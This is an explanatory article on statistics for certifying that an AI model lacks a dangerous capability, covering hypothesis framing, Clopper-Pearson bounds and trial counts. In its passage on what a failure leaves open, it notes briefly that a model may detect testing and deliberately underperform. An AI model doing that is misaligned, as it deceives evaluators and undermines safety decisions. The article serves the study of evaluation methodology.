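# Statistical methods for certifying that a dangerous capability is absent

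## Capability tests and the claims drawn from failures

Statistical methods for certifying that a dangerous capability is absent turn an AI model's failures on tests into a claim about the model, with a stated chance that the claim is wrong. In these tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, people try to get a model to do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen, and score whether it worked. Developers run the tests before they release a model, and they increasingly rely on outside evaluators as well, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

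In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued that developers must be able to identify dangerous capabilities and that the findings should inform decisions about training, deployment and security. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes the evaluations of the time as mostly defining an undesirable behaviour and then trying to elicit it through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke the behaviour) and other custom techniques. Testers who elicit the behaviour have direct evidence that the model can produce it, while those who fail can report only what they tried.

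Companies still act on findings that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ties its safeguards to capability thresholds. A model crosses the CBRN-3 threshold when it can "significantly assist" people with basic technical training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet far enough below this threshold to release it under the lower of two safety standards. It could not rule out that the next model, Claude Opus 4, needed the higher standard, so it applied that standard as a precaution. Anthropic said in its announcement that it may remove or adjust those protections if it later concludes that Opus 4 has not crossed the threshold.

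Later decisions have the same structure. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. It judged the model's risk in this area to be no higher than that of Claude Mythos 5, and therefore gave it the same protections as Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. Wrongly concluding at one of these points that a capability is absent removes a safeguard the model needed, while wrongly concluding that it is present costs money, causes delay, and keeps a useful model from people who would have used it harmlessly.

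### Three meanings of absence

"The model lacks the capability" can mean at least three things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

The strongest claim is an inability claim, that the model cannot do the task whatever prompting, tools, fine-tuning and effort people use to elicit the capability. Failed tests give this claim very little support. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the best a model can do. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error) in a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the software and tools around it, it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them when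 allowed several.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing probabilities. A model that rarely produces the harmful output fails a test almost as reliably as one that cannot produce it, so the failures hardly shift the odds between the two. A model may also fail because it does not try. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that a model can exactly reproduce the behaviour of one that lacks an ability, so any argument for absence from behaviour alone must assume that the model cooperates.

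Some decisions do not require the inability claim. Barnett and Thiergart note that if the worry is misuse, it is enough that no attacker can elicit what the evaluators could not. This weaker claim is still demanding, because evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a state with large resources and its own specialists. If the worry is a misaligned system acting by itself, the weaker claim is not enough, since such a system might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit.

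A rate claim is the more modest claim that, under a stated procedure, the model's success rate is below a stated threshold. Statistics can support this claim directly. However, Kaur stresses that the rate depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the way of sampling trials, as well as on the model. Changing any of the first four changes the rate even if the model stays the same. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, describes a capability claim made without stating the elicitation used as "really just a claim about a testing configuration". The audit cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation made much more difference on certain agentic tasks than changing the model version.

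The remaining version, an uplift claim, holds that access to the model raises human performance on a harmful task by less than a stated margin, compared with the other resources those people have. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, describes the purpose of a dangerous-capability evaluation as finding what risk the model adds beyond the tools an actor already has. The CBRN-3 threshold, which uses the phrase "significantly assist", also concerns uplift. Anthropic makes an uplift claim in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, where it judges, with some uncertainty, that the model gives limited uplift to actors who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons.

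If the inability claim is true, the rate claim is true for every procedure and every threshold above zero, but a true rate claim does not imply inability, as GPT-4 Turbo showed. The uplift claim is separate from both. A model that never completes a task on its own may supply the step that a novice was missing. Conversely, someone with a textbook and a search engine may gain almost nothing from a model that answers every question correctly. Uplift also depends on which task the researchers measure. CSIS reports one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also reports a 153-person laboratory trial with models from mid-2025, in which access to AI had no significant effect on whether participants completed the multistage work.

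### What a success shows and what a failure leaves open

In a simple example task, an evaluator sets up a server with a known flaw, hides a random 32-character string in a protected file, and gives the model a terminal and one hour. The model succeeds if it returns the string.

A string of 32 random characters is practically impossible to guess, so if the model returns it and the logs confirm that it did not leak some other way, the model broke in. The claim that the model cannot do this task is then false, however many later attempts fail. Kaur allows for a small chance that the finding is spurious. If that chance is 1 percent, one reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by a hundred.

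Even so, a success shows only that the model can succeed on this server, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. One success in 200 trials refutes the inability claim but is compatible with a success rate under 5 percent. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training improves reasoning in language models, counts a task as feasible for a model only if the probability of success is clearly above zero, to separate stable capability from lucky guesses.

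Suppose the hour runs out and no string appears. The model may lack the skill, or it may succeed one time in five and have failed this time. A model with that success rate fails five times in a row about one time in three. It may have refused because its developer trained it to refuse requests that look like hacking. The prompt may have been poor, the hour too short, or the model may have lacked a tool that any real attacker would have had. The evaluator may have misconfigured the server so that nobody could reach the flaw. The model may also have detected that it was being tested and performed below its ability.

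More trials help with only one of these explanations, bad luck. If the server is broken, for example, all thousand attempts will fail. The other explanations are also plausible, since Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. Still, bad luck is the explanation that statistics can quantify, and doing so requires a few terms.

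### The vocabulary of testing

Each attempt at the server task under the same fixed procedure is a trial, scored as success or failure. The success rate, p, is the share of trials in which the model would succeed over an endless run. The evaluator can't observe p directly, so they infer it from the few successes, or none, that they see. Before starting, the evaluator sets a threshold, p0, the success rate at or above which the capability counts as present for the decision at hand. In this example, p0 is 10 percent and there are 30 trials.

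A test compares two hypotheses. The tester keeps the null hypothesis unless there is strong evidence against it, and the alternative hypothesis is its opposite. Here the null is "p is 10 percent or more", and the tester decides in advance to reject it if all 30 trials fail. Rejecting it amounts to certifying, at a stated error rate, that p is below p0. Such a rejection rests on probability, unlike the returned string, which refutes the inability claim outright.

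The tester can make two kinds of error. A Type I error is rejecting a true null, which here means certifying a model that has the capability. A model with a true success rate of exactly 10 percent fails all 30 trials about 4.2 percent of the time, and a more capable model does so less often, so the probability of such a false certification is at most about 4.2 percent. A Type II error is keeping a false null, which here means withholding the certificate from a model that lacks the capability.

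Power is the probability that the test rejects the null when a stated alternative is true. If the model's real success rate is 1 percent, it fails all 30 trials 74 percent of the time, so the test has 74 percent power against that alternative and a Type II error rate of 26 percent. If the real rate is 2 percent, power drops to 55 percent, so a power figure is meaningful only when reported with its alternative.

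The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as unfavourable to the null as those observed, if the null were true. Testers calculate it using the version of the null that is hardest to reject, here a success rate of exactly 10 percent. No successes in 30 trials gives a p-value of 0.042, and one success gives 0.18. Testers reject the null when the p-value is no higher than a level chosen beforehand, customarily 5 percent. The calculation assumes that the model has the capability, so a p-value of 0.042 does not mean there is a 4.2 percent chance that it does.

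The confidence level is 100 percent minus the tolerated error rate, and is usually 95 percent. It describes how often a rule is right over many uses. A 95 percent upper confidence bound is calculated from the data by a rule that puts it below the true success rate in at most 5 percent of uses. For no successes in 30 trials, the bound is 9.5 percent, just under the threshold, which agrees with the rejection.

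### Two ways to frame the test

The tester could have started from the opposite baseline, that the capability is absent, and looked for evidence against it. Regulators face the same choice when they decide whether a formerly radioactive site is clean enough to release. *The Planning Phase of the Data Life Cycle* (2000), an appendix to a US Environmental Protection Agency survey manual, describes both options. In its Scenario A, the null hypothesis is that the site exceeds the permitted limit, and the site passes only if the measurements give significant evidence that it does not. In Scenario B, the null hypothesis is that the site is indistinguishable from natural background radiation, and the site passes unless the measurements give significant evidence of contamination.

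With plenty of data the two scenarios often agree. With little data they give different answers, because the usual result is then "not significant", which fails the site in Scenario A and passes it in Scenario B. According to a later EPA manual, *Evaluate the Survey Results* (2009), a survey with too little power wrongly holds back acceptable material more often under Scenario A and wrongly releases unacceptable material more often under Scenario B.

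The server task shows the size of the effect. If the null is "absent", meaning a success rate of exactly zero, a single success rejects it, so a model passes only if every trial fails. With "present at 10 percent or more" as the null, a model passes if it has few enough successes to give a p-value of 5 percent or lower. The table gives the chance of passing for two models, one exactly at the 10 percent threshold and one well below it.

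| Trials | Null "absent": model with p = 10% passes | Null "absent": model with p = 1% passes | Null "present": model with p = 10% passes | Null "present": model with p = 1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 4% | 74% | 4% | 74% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | 2% | 99.7% |

With five trials and "absent" as the null, a model at the threshold passes more often than not, even when the tester follows the rules. With "present" as the null, even a model that completely lacks the capability can't pass on five trials, because certification requires at least 29. The two tests happen to agree at 30 trials, but at 100 the one with "absent" as the null is stricter. It fails most models with a 1 percent success rate, since 1 percent is more than zero, while the test with "present" as the null allows up to four successes and passes nearly all of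 them.

The choice of null hypothesis determines which error rate the tester fixes in advance and which depends on the amount of testing. If the null is that the capability is present, certifying a dangerous model is a Type I error, and the tester caps its rate at 5 percent regardless of the number of trials. If the null is that the capability is absent, certifying a dangerous model is a Type II error, which becomes more likely with fewer trials. A developer who wants a pass therefore has a reason to run more trials under the first null and fewer under the second. Uplift results need similar caution. In the 153-person trial, "no significant effect" means that the researchers did not reject a null of no effect, which is different from showing that the effect lies below some margin.

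Testers cannot always start by assuming that the hazard is present, because the closer the limit is to zero, the more measurements it takes to show that anything is below it. In a review of the radiological manual, EPA's Science Advisory Board accepted Scenario B, which starts from the opposite assumption, only for this situation. It also required surveyors to do a power analysis afterwards to prove that their survey could have caught a site that should have failed. AI evaluators face the same difficulty wherever even a very rare success would be intolerable.

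The choice of framing depends partly on who should bear the burden of proof. Anthropic's handling of Opus 4 resembled Scenario A, though without a formal test. The company lacked the evidence to rule out the need for stricter protections, so it applied them.

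## What a test result can refute by logic and by probability

In the server task, one returned string contradicts the claim that the model can never break in. Thirty failures are logically consistent with the model having the capability, so a certificate based on them depends on how improbable they would be if it did. Statisticians and philosophers have argued for about a century over how strongly such improbability counts against a claim.

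### One success against any number of failures

For a fixed test procedure, the claim that the model never succeeds is the hypothesis p = 0. If p is 0, no trial succeeds. Trial 17 succeeded, so p is not 0. This argument, which rejects a hypothesis because one of its consequences is false, is called modus tollens, and it needs no significance test. In *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)*, the psychologist Jacob Cohen (1994) imagines a colleague who believes that a rare disease does not exist in some population, finds one case in a sample of 30, and then worries about which test to run and whether he has enough power, even though the one case already refutes his belief. Trott, in *Who's afraid of the null hypothesis?*, calls such a finding an existence proof, and adds that one black swan refutes "all swans are white" but leaves it possible that most swans are white.

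No number of failures can refute by logic the claim that p is above 0. If the trials are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero unless p is 1. A failure therefore refutes by logic only a success rate of 100 percent. A model with a one-in-a-million success rate has a 99.9 percent chance of failing a thousand times in a row, and a 37 percent chance of failing a million times in a row.

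The philosopher Karl Popper built an account of science on this asymmetry. *A Note on Statistical Hypothesis Testing* (Widaman, 2023) summarises his view that scientists should state in advance which outcome would falsify their theory, because no outcome can prove it. An evaluator who wants reassurance about a model faces the same problem. One success would refute the claim that the model never succeeds, but no run of failures can prove that claim or, equivalently, refute the claim that it sometimes succeeds. To rule something out, the evaluator therefore has to pick a definite success rate above zero and accept a weaker refutation, by probability rather than by logic.

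### From impossible to improbable

Suppose the threshold p0 is 1 percent and a model fails all 299 trials. If its success rate p is exactly 1 percent, the chance of this result is 0.99^299, or 4.95 percent. We use 299 because it is the smallest number of trials for which this chance is below 5 percent. Out of a thousand models with a 1 percent success rate, about 50 would fail all 299 trials.

A tester who nevertheless rejects p = 1 percent relies on an argument from R. A. Fisher, the British statistician who did most to make significance tests standard. Fisher put it as a disjunction: either "an exceptionally rare event has occurred" or the hypothesis is false. Hosni and Landes (2025), in *What Follows from all that Data?*, break the reasoning into its premises. For the 299 failures it runs as follows:

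1. All 299 trials failed.
2. If p were 1 percent, a result this unfavourable to that value would occur less than 5 percent of the time.
3. So either something improbable has happened or p is not 1 percent.
4. Improbable things of this sort do not happen.
5. So p is not 1 percent.

The record of failures is an observation, and the 5 percent figure follows by arithmetic if the trials are independent. The disjunction follows from these two by logic alone. The only doubtful step is the claim that improbable things do not happen, which Hosni and Landes identify with Cournot's principle and describe as a metaphysical assumption about probability. Read literally, the claim is false. *A fuzzy take on the logical issues of statistical hypothesis testing* (2021) points out that any outcome with a non-zero probability under the hypothesis can occur.

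Logic also doesn't determine how improbable a result must be before we reject a hypothesis. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) gives the example of boys outnumbering girls at birth 82 times in a row. If either sex is equally likely to outnumber the other, the probability of this is 2^−82, or about 2 in 10^25. Almost anyone would reject the hypothesis given that result, but the argument has the same form when the probability is 4.95 percent.

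One repair is to state the assumption explicitly. *Random Variables aren't Random* (2025) adds an auxiliary hypothesis that the observed result is not exceptionally rare, which makes the reasoning deductive again. The data then refute the combination of "p is 1 percent" and "this result is not exceptionally rare". The tester still has to choose which of the two statements to give up, so the repair makes the logic valid without adding any evidence.

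### Cohen's member of Congress

Researchers often shorten this reasoning to the following argument: if the hypothesis is true, these data are unlikely; the data occurred; therefore the hypothesis is unlikely. Cohen shows that this argument is invalid with an example from Pollard and Richardson: if a person is an American, that person is probably not a member of Congress; this person is a member of Congress; therefore this person is probably not an American.

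Both premises are true. Congress has 535 voting members in a country of roughly 340 million people, so the "p-value" is below two in a million, far smaller than anything an evaluator is likely to report. Yet the conclusion that a member of Congress is probably not American is false, because only Americans can sit in Congress. Cohen also gives a valid version, in which Martians are never members of Congress, so a member of Congress is not a Martian. Modus tollens is no longer valid when "never" is weakened to "probably not".

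Cook (2011), in *Significance testing and Congress*, gives the most useful explanation of what has gone wrong. Being in Congress is rare among Americans, but it is rarer still among everyone else. An improbable result counts against a hypothesis only if some alternative makes that result more probable. The statistician Jerzy Neyman (1956) had made a similar point in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, arguing that no purely probabilistic theory of tests is possible without alternative hypotheses. In the server test, a tester who rejects a p of 1 percent has such an alternative. If p is 0.1 percent, 299 straight failures have a probability of 74 percent, fifteen times their probability if p is 1 percent.

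Widaman thinks that Cohen set the problem up wrongly. In Widaman's version, the opening premise stays categorical (if the null hypothesis is true, the predicted outcome will not occur) and the observation is uncertain instead. This seems only to move the difficulty, because nobody doubts that the 299 trials failed, while the categorical premise, "if p is 1 percent, 299 trials will not all fail", is wrong about one time in twenty. *To P or not to P* (2013) reports a different objection from Hagen, that Fisher's null hypothesis concerns a population and Cohen's syllogism concerns the sample. Restated in those terms, meeting a member of Congress leaves three possibilities: the meeting was a fluke, the person belongs to some other population where members of Congress are less rare, or, as most people would think most likely, whoever picked the person did not pick at random.

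A rejected hypothesis can still be probable even when it has a good rival. Cohen's second example shows this, and Cook's point does not undermine it. About 2 percent of adults have schizophrenia. A screening test correctly flags 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 3 percent of everyone else. A positive result is about thirty times more probable in a person with the illness than in a person without it, so it is "significant" evidence against being healthy. Yet of 1,000 people tested, about 50 test positive, and about 30 of those are healthy.

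The same can happen with models. Suppose 980 of 1,000 models have a success rate of exactly 1 percent, which is the threshold, and the other 20 never succeed. All 20 incapable models pass the 299-trial test, and so do about 49 of the others. About seven in ten certificates then go to models at the threshold, even though every tester followed the rules. The chance that a rejected hypothesis is true depends on the share of all tested models for which it is true, and a p-value does not include that share.

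### Neyman's answer: a rule for behaviour

Neyman described the last step, from test result to conclusion, as a decision rather than as reasoning. *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science* (1957) criticises an example in Fisher's textbook about the inheritance of coat colour in mice. Fisher found a p-value below 0.01 and wrote that "therefore the departures from proportionality are not fortuitous". Neyman replied that this does not follow, because even if the mice conformed exactly to the assumed model, a result like this would occur about one time in a hundred. In his view, Fisher had taken a calculated risk and decided, by "an act of will", to behave from then on as if the departures were real. Neyman called this inductive behaviour.

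What justifies the behaviour is the error rate of the rule behind it. For every value the unknown quantity might have, one works out how often the rule leads to each action. Neyman called the resulting list the performance characteristic of the rule. For the rule "certify if all 299 trials fail" it looks like this:

| True success rate | Chance that the tester certifies the model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
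| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.95% |
| 2% | 0.24% |
| 5% | about 2 in 10 million |

The table doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the model. Among the thousand hypothetical models, 49 of the 980 at the threshold passed, which is the 5 percent the rule allows. The rule limits how many capable models get certificates, but it doesn't guarantee how many of the certified models lack the capability.

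Neyman also disliked Fisher's habit of using the same significance level everywhere. He argued that the level should depend on how serious a mistake would be, and suggested about 0.001 where wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would have grave consequences. With a 1 percent threshold, that raises the number of consecutive failures required from 299 to 688. People can also guard against a danger without believing it is real. Neyman bought insurance for flights he was convinced would not crash, and Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4 were a similar precaution.

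In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction* (1955), Fisher listed "inductive behavior" among the phrases that embodied fallacies, and objected to treating the significance tests of scientific research as acceptance procedures that lead to decisions. In *The Nature of Probability*, he granted that mathematicians are experts in exact deduction but thought it a mistake to suppose them particularly good at induction. His objection to treating tests as acceptance procedures has less force for a developer choosing whether to release a model, because that choice is an acceptance procedure. It keeps some force for anyone who wants to know about one particular model, because a low error rate over many models gives only limited assurance that this one was not passed by mistake.

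Neyman (1977) argues in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* that the chance mechanism is a guess and what counts as success is subjective, but deducing rules of action from the two is mathematics. It is a theorem that this rule certifies at most 5 percent of the time if the trials are independent and each succeeds with probability 1 percent or more. The theorem does not prove that this model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, so acting on that claim is a decision.

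### From single values to a threshold and a bound

So far we have rejected only one value, p = 1 percent. This is a sharp null hypothesis because it fixes the probability of every possible outcome. A certificate requires rejecting "p is 1 percent or more", which is a composite null hypothesis because it includes every value from 1 to 100 percent.

Rejecting the composite null "p is at least p0" means rejecting the sharp null at every value of p from p0 upward. Rejecting p0 itself is enough, because the probability of n failures in n trials, (1 − p)^n, falls as p rises. If 299 failures in 299 trials are too improbable at 1 percent, they are even more improbable at 2 percent or 40 percent. The same holds for a test that tolerates a few successes, since the probability of at most k successes also falls as p rises. Rejecting all these values leaves the claim "p is below p0".

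The chance of a false certification is at most 5 percent, even though the tester runs many tests that each carry a 5 percent risk. The model has only one true success rate, and a false certification requires the tester to reject that value, however many other values are also rejected.

To produce a confidence bound with the same procedure, the tester tries every value of p between 0 and 1, rather than a single threshold, and keeps those that the data do not reject. After 299 failures, the tester keeps 0.5 percent, where that result has a 22 percent chance, and 0.9 percent, where it has a 6.7 percent chance, but rejects 1 percent. The cut-off is 0.997 percent, which is the 95 percent upper confidence bound and can be calculated directly with a short formula. If one of the 299 trials had succeeded, a result of at most one success would have had a 20 percent chance at p = 1 percent, so the tester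 would have kept that value and the bound would have risen to about 1.6 percent.

Statisticians call this inverting the test. It works because the bound lies below the true success rate only when the tester has rejected that rate, which happens in at most 5 percent of uses.

That statement is about the procedure before the data come in, when the bound has at least a 95 percent chance of landing at or above p. Once the trials have fixed the bound at 0.997 percent, p is either above it or not. Neyman warned in a 1956 note that probability statements about random quantities usually stop being valid once particular values replace those quantities.

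Cohen was hostile to significance testing, but he accepted its use for trying to reject a definite value that a theory predicts. He linked this "strong" form to Popper and thought it could be even more useful as a confidence interval. In capability tests, a reader whose own threshold is 2 percent, or half a percent, can use a published bound of 0.997 percent without asking the evaluator to run the test again.

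### When the sharp null is "no effect on anyone"

In experiments on people, "sharp null" usually has another meaning, which goes back to Fisher's 1935 tea experiment. A colleague claimed she could tell whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first, and Fisher gave her eight cups, four of each kind. According to *R. A. Fisher's Exact Test Revisited* (2024), his null hypothesis was that all 70 ways of sorting the cups into two groups of four were equally probable. She sorted all eight correctly, which had a 1 in 70 chance, or 1.4 percent, under that hypothesis.

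The same reasoning applies to an uplift trial with eight participants in place of the cups. The researchers pick four at random to have access to the model, and everyone attempts the same laboratory task. The sharp null is that access changed no participant's result, so each person would have succeeded or failed regardless of assignment. Under that hypothesis the results are fixed and only the assignment is random. If exactly four people succeed and they are the four with access, the probability of that match under the null is again 1 in 70, and the researchers reject the null.

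The researchers then conclude that access changed somebody's result. If all four successes had been in the group without access, that would have been just as unlikely to happen by chance, and would have suggested that the model hindered people. Either result leads the researchers to reject "nobody was affected" in favor of "somebody was", so rejecting a null of no effect can show that uplift is present but never that it is absent.

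Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show absence either. If three of the four people with access to the model succeed and only one of the four without it does, the p-value is 24 percent and we don't reject the null, although the trial hardly suggests that the model was useless. The naturalist Hugo Buchanan-Wollaston complained about this misuse in a 1935 letter to *Nature*, which Inman (1994) reprints in *Karl Pearson and R. A. Fisher on Statistical Tests*. He wrote that people were using one test both to refute a hypothesis and to prove its reverse, when over a large range of results "judgment must be reserved".

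Cohen argued that a hypothesis of exactly zero effect is always false, so a test with enough data will always reject it. He cites an unpublished study by Meehl and Lykken, who cross-tabulated 15 facts about 57,000 Minnesota high school students and found all 105 pairings statistically significant. Those comparisons were not randomised, and Cohen allows that the zero-effect null may have a valid use in true experiments. Still, a large enough uplift trial could reject it because of a gain too small to matter. To argue that a dangerous capability is absent, researchers have to make the feared effect the null hypothesis (for example, "access raises the success rate by 10 percentage points or more") and reject that.

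### What else a refutation can hit

A hypothesis about a model predicts test results only when combined with assumptions about the server, the scorer and the trials. Paul Meehl made this point about theories in psychology, and Widaman writes it out in symbols. If a theory T and auxiliary assumptions A, B and C together imply an outcome that does not occur, it follows only that at least one of T, A, B and C is false.

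Even the logical refutation of p = 0 holds only if the string was secret. If someone had left a copy in a log file that the model could read, returning the string would show only that the model can read a file. A question-and-answer test has the same weakness when the answers have leaked into the model's training data. One reader of Trott's essay made a similar point about swans, that someone still has to establish that the black bird is a swan.

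A leak makes a model look more capable than it is, which usually leads to an unnecessary safeguard. When testers reject "p is 1 percent or more", a faulty assumption can instead make the model look less capable than it is. Suppose the scoring script misses half of all successes. A model with a true success rate of 1 percent then has a recorded rate of 0.5 percent, and its chance of 299 recorded failures in 299 attempts rises from 4.95 percent to 22 percent.

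Whether the trials are independent matters even more. Suppose the 299 trials are 23 different tasks attempted 13 times each, and the model either always solves a given task or never does. Repeating a task would add no information. If the model can solve 1 percent of all tasks of this kind, the chance that it fails every trial is 0.99^23, or 79 percent. Running each task 130 times instead of 13 would not change that figure.

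## Upper bounds on a success rate from few or no successes

After 299 straight failures, trying every value of p gave an upper bound of 0.997 percent. A short formula gives the same bound directly, and a longer one covers results with a few successes. Both formulas assume that the scorer catches every success and that the trials are independent.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose an evaluator runs n trials and counts k successes. If each trial succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing k or fewer successes is

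P(k or fewer) = Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i), summing over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials succeed. Provided at least one trial failed, this chance falls steadily from 1 to 0 as p rises from 0 to 1, so it equals the tolerated error rate α at exactly one value of p. That value is the upper bound, because the evaluator rejects every higher rate.

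Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, derived limits of this kind, now called Clopper-Pearson bounds. They also published charts for reading off the limits or planning a sample size. Software now computes the upper bound as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to decide when a language model should answer a question and when it should abstain. It chooses a cut-off that keeps the upper bound on the model's error rate below a set limit.

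When no trial succeeds, only the first term of the sum remains, which is (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to α and solving for p gives

upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n).

For ten failures in ten trials at 95 percent confidence, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 25.9 percent.

A simpler approximation to the bound is 3/n. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, so the bound is close to 2.996/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read of operations with no complications, and recommended it for more than 30 patients. The rule always slightly overestimates the bound. It gives 30 percent instead of 25.9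 percent for ten trials and 10 percent instead of 9.5 percent for 30, and the difference is negligible by 299.

### Why the usual approximation fails near zero

Many textbooks give a quicker bound, which treats the observed share of successes as if it followed a normal (bell-shaped) curve. If s is the observed share, k/n, the one-sided 95 percent bound is s + 1.645 × √(s(1 − s)/n). With no successes, both terms are zero, so the bound would imply that the model never succeeds, even after a single failed trial. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a paper in emergency medicine, warns that researchers cannot use the common approximate methods when a study records no adverse events.

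The formula still gives too low a bound when there is one success. For one success in 299 trials, it gives 0.88 percent, while the exact bound is about 1.6 percent. An evaluator using the formula with a 1 percent threshold would therefore certify a model after either zero or one success. A model with a true rate of 1 percent produces one of these results 20 percent of the time, which is four times the stated error rate.

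The formula has two faults. It uses a symmetrical normal curve, but the possible counts of a rare event cluster near zero with a tail to the right. It also estimates the margin of error from the same sample as the rate, so a sample that happens to contain too few successes lowers both the estimate and the margin. Calculating the margin from the threshold instead fixes only the second fault. The evaluator could then certify after 268 straight failures, but a model at the 1 percent threshold fails that many times in a row 6.8 percent of the time.

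The normal approximation is poor in small samples even when the observed rate is well above zero. For three successes in ten trials, Park and Leemis give a 95 percent interval of 1.6 to 58.4 percent by the normal formula and 6.7 to 65.2 percent by Clopper-Pearson.

Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson bound "exact" because its error rate never exceeds α, whatever the true p. The error rate is often well below α, though, because successes come in whole numbers. The 100-trial test with a 10 percent threshold, for example, has an error rate of only 2.4 percent, because allowing a fifth success would raise it to 5.8 percent. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes the choice between exact and approximate methods as a trade-off and notes that some regulators require exact ones. The exact bound seems clearly better for certifying absence, since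 the approximation errs by setting the upper bound too low.

Other methods keep the guarantee but need more data to reach the same bound. Wang and colleagues also allow a bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which is faster to compute. For 299 failures in 299 trials, this bound is 7.1 percent, about seven times the exact bound.

### How many trials a threshold requires

By the zero-success formula, an evaluator who observes no successes needs at least ln α / ln(1 − p0) trials, rounded up, to certify that p is below p0.

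| Threshold p0 | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Lowering the success-rate threshold tenfold requires about ten times as many trials at the same confidence level, while raising confidence from 95 to 99 percent requires only about 50 percent more.

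Kaur compared these requirements with eight widely used sets of test prompts. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed for a 1 percent threshold, but the largest has 2,100, which is too few for 0.1 percent. On StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, a model with a harm rate of 0.1 percent would produce no harmful output 73 percent of the time. If a model produces no harmful output on the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57 percent. Kaur points out that laboratories already have the numbers they need to report such a bound.

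### What 95 percent confidence covers

For Clopper and Pearson too, confidence was the share of a rule's predictions that turn out correct in the long run.

Suppose 100 evaluators each run 299 trials on the same model, whose true success rate is exactly 1 percent. On average, about five of them see no successes and report an upper bound of 0.997 percent, which is wrong because it is below the true rate. About 15 see one success and report 1.6 percent, and the other 80 report higher bounds. The bounds in both of these groups are correct. A reader cannot distinguish any of the five wrong reports from a report on a model that never succeeds.

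The 95 percent is also a minimum over all possible success rates. Ten trials can never give a bound below 25.9 percent, so the bound is always correct for a model with a success rate of 5 percent, and correct 95.1 percent of the time for a model with a rate of 26 percent. Neither figure is the probability that a particular model's success rate lies below its bound, which would require a Bayesian calculation with a prior.

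The bound is also not an estimate of the success rate, and using it as one can mislead. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the test's false-positive rate was at most 0.023 percent. If her parents had used that figure as the actual rate, they would have calculated a 1.8 percent chance that she had the disorder. The paper's own estimate of the false-positive rate, one in 14,000, gives 5.3 percent. Using the upper bound may seem cautious, but here it would have made the disorder seem about a third as likely.

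An evaluator could make the same mistake by using the upper bound on a scoring program's false-alarm rate to judge whether a reported success is real. The success would then look more doubtful than it is. An upper bound is cautious only when a higher rate means more danger.

Readers also need to know whether a published 95 percent limit is one-sided or two-sided. A two-sided interval divides the 5 percent between its ends, so its upper limit has an error rate of 2.5 percent. For ten failures in ten trials, that limit is 31 percent instead of 26. Evaluators have to choose between the two before they see the data. A 2004 change to StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, broke this rule. Its author reversed the change in 2007 because the intervals no longer had 95 percent coverage for some true rates. An evaluator who normally reports two-sided intervals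 but switches to the one-sided bound after seeing zero successes has the same problem. With ten trials and a true rate of 26 percent, this evaluator's intervals miss the true rate about 7 percent of the time.

### How often a safe model passes

The 299-trial rule denies a certificate to many models that deserve one, including about a quarter of those with a true success rate of 0.1 percent and more than three quarters of those at 0.5 percent. A model fails if it succeeds even once, and a model at 0.5 percent averages about 1.5 successes in 299 trials.

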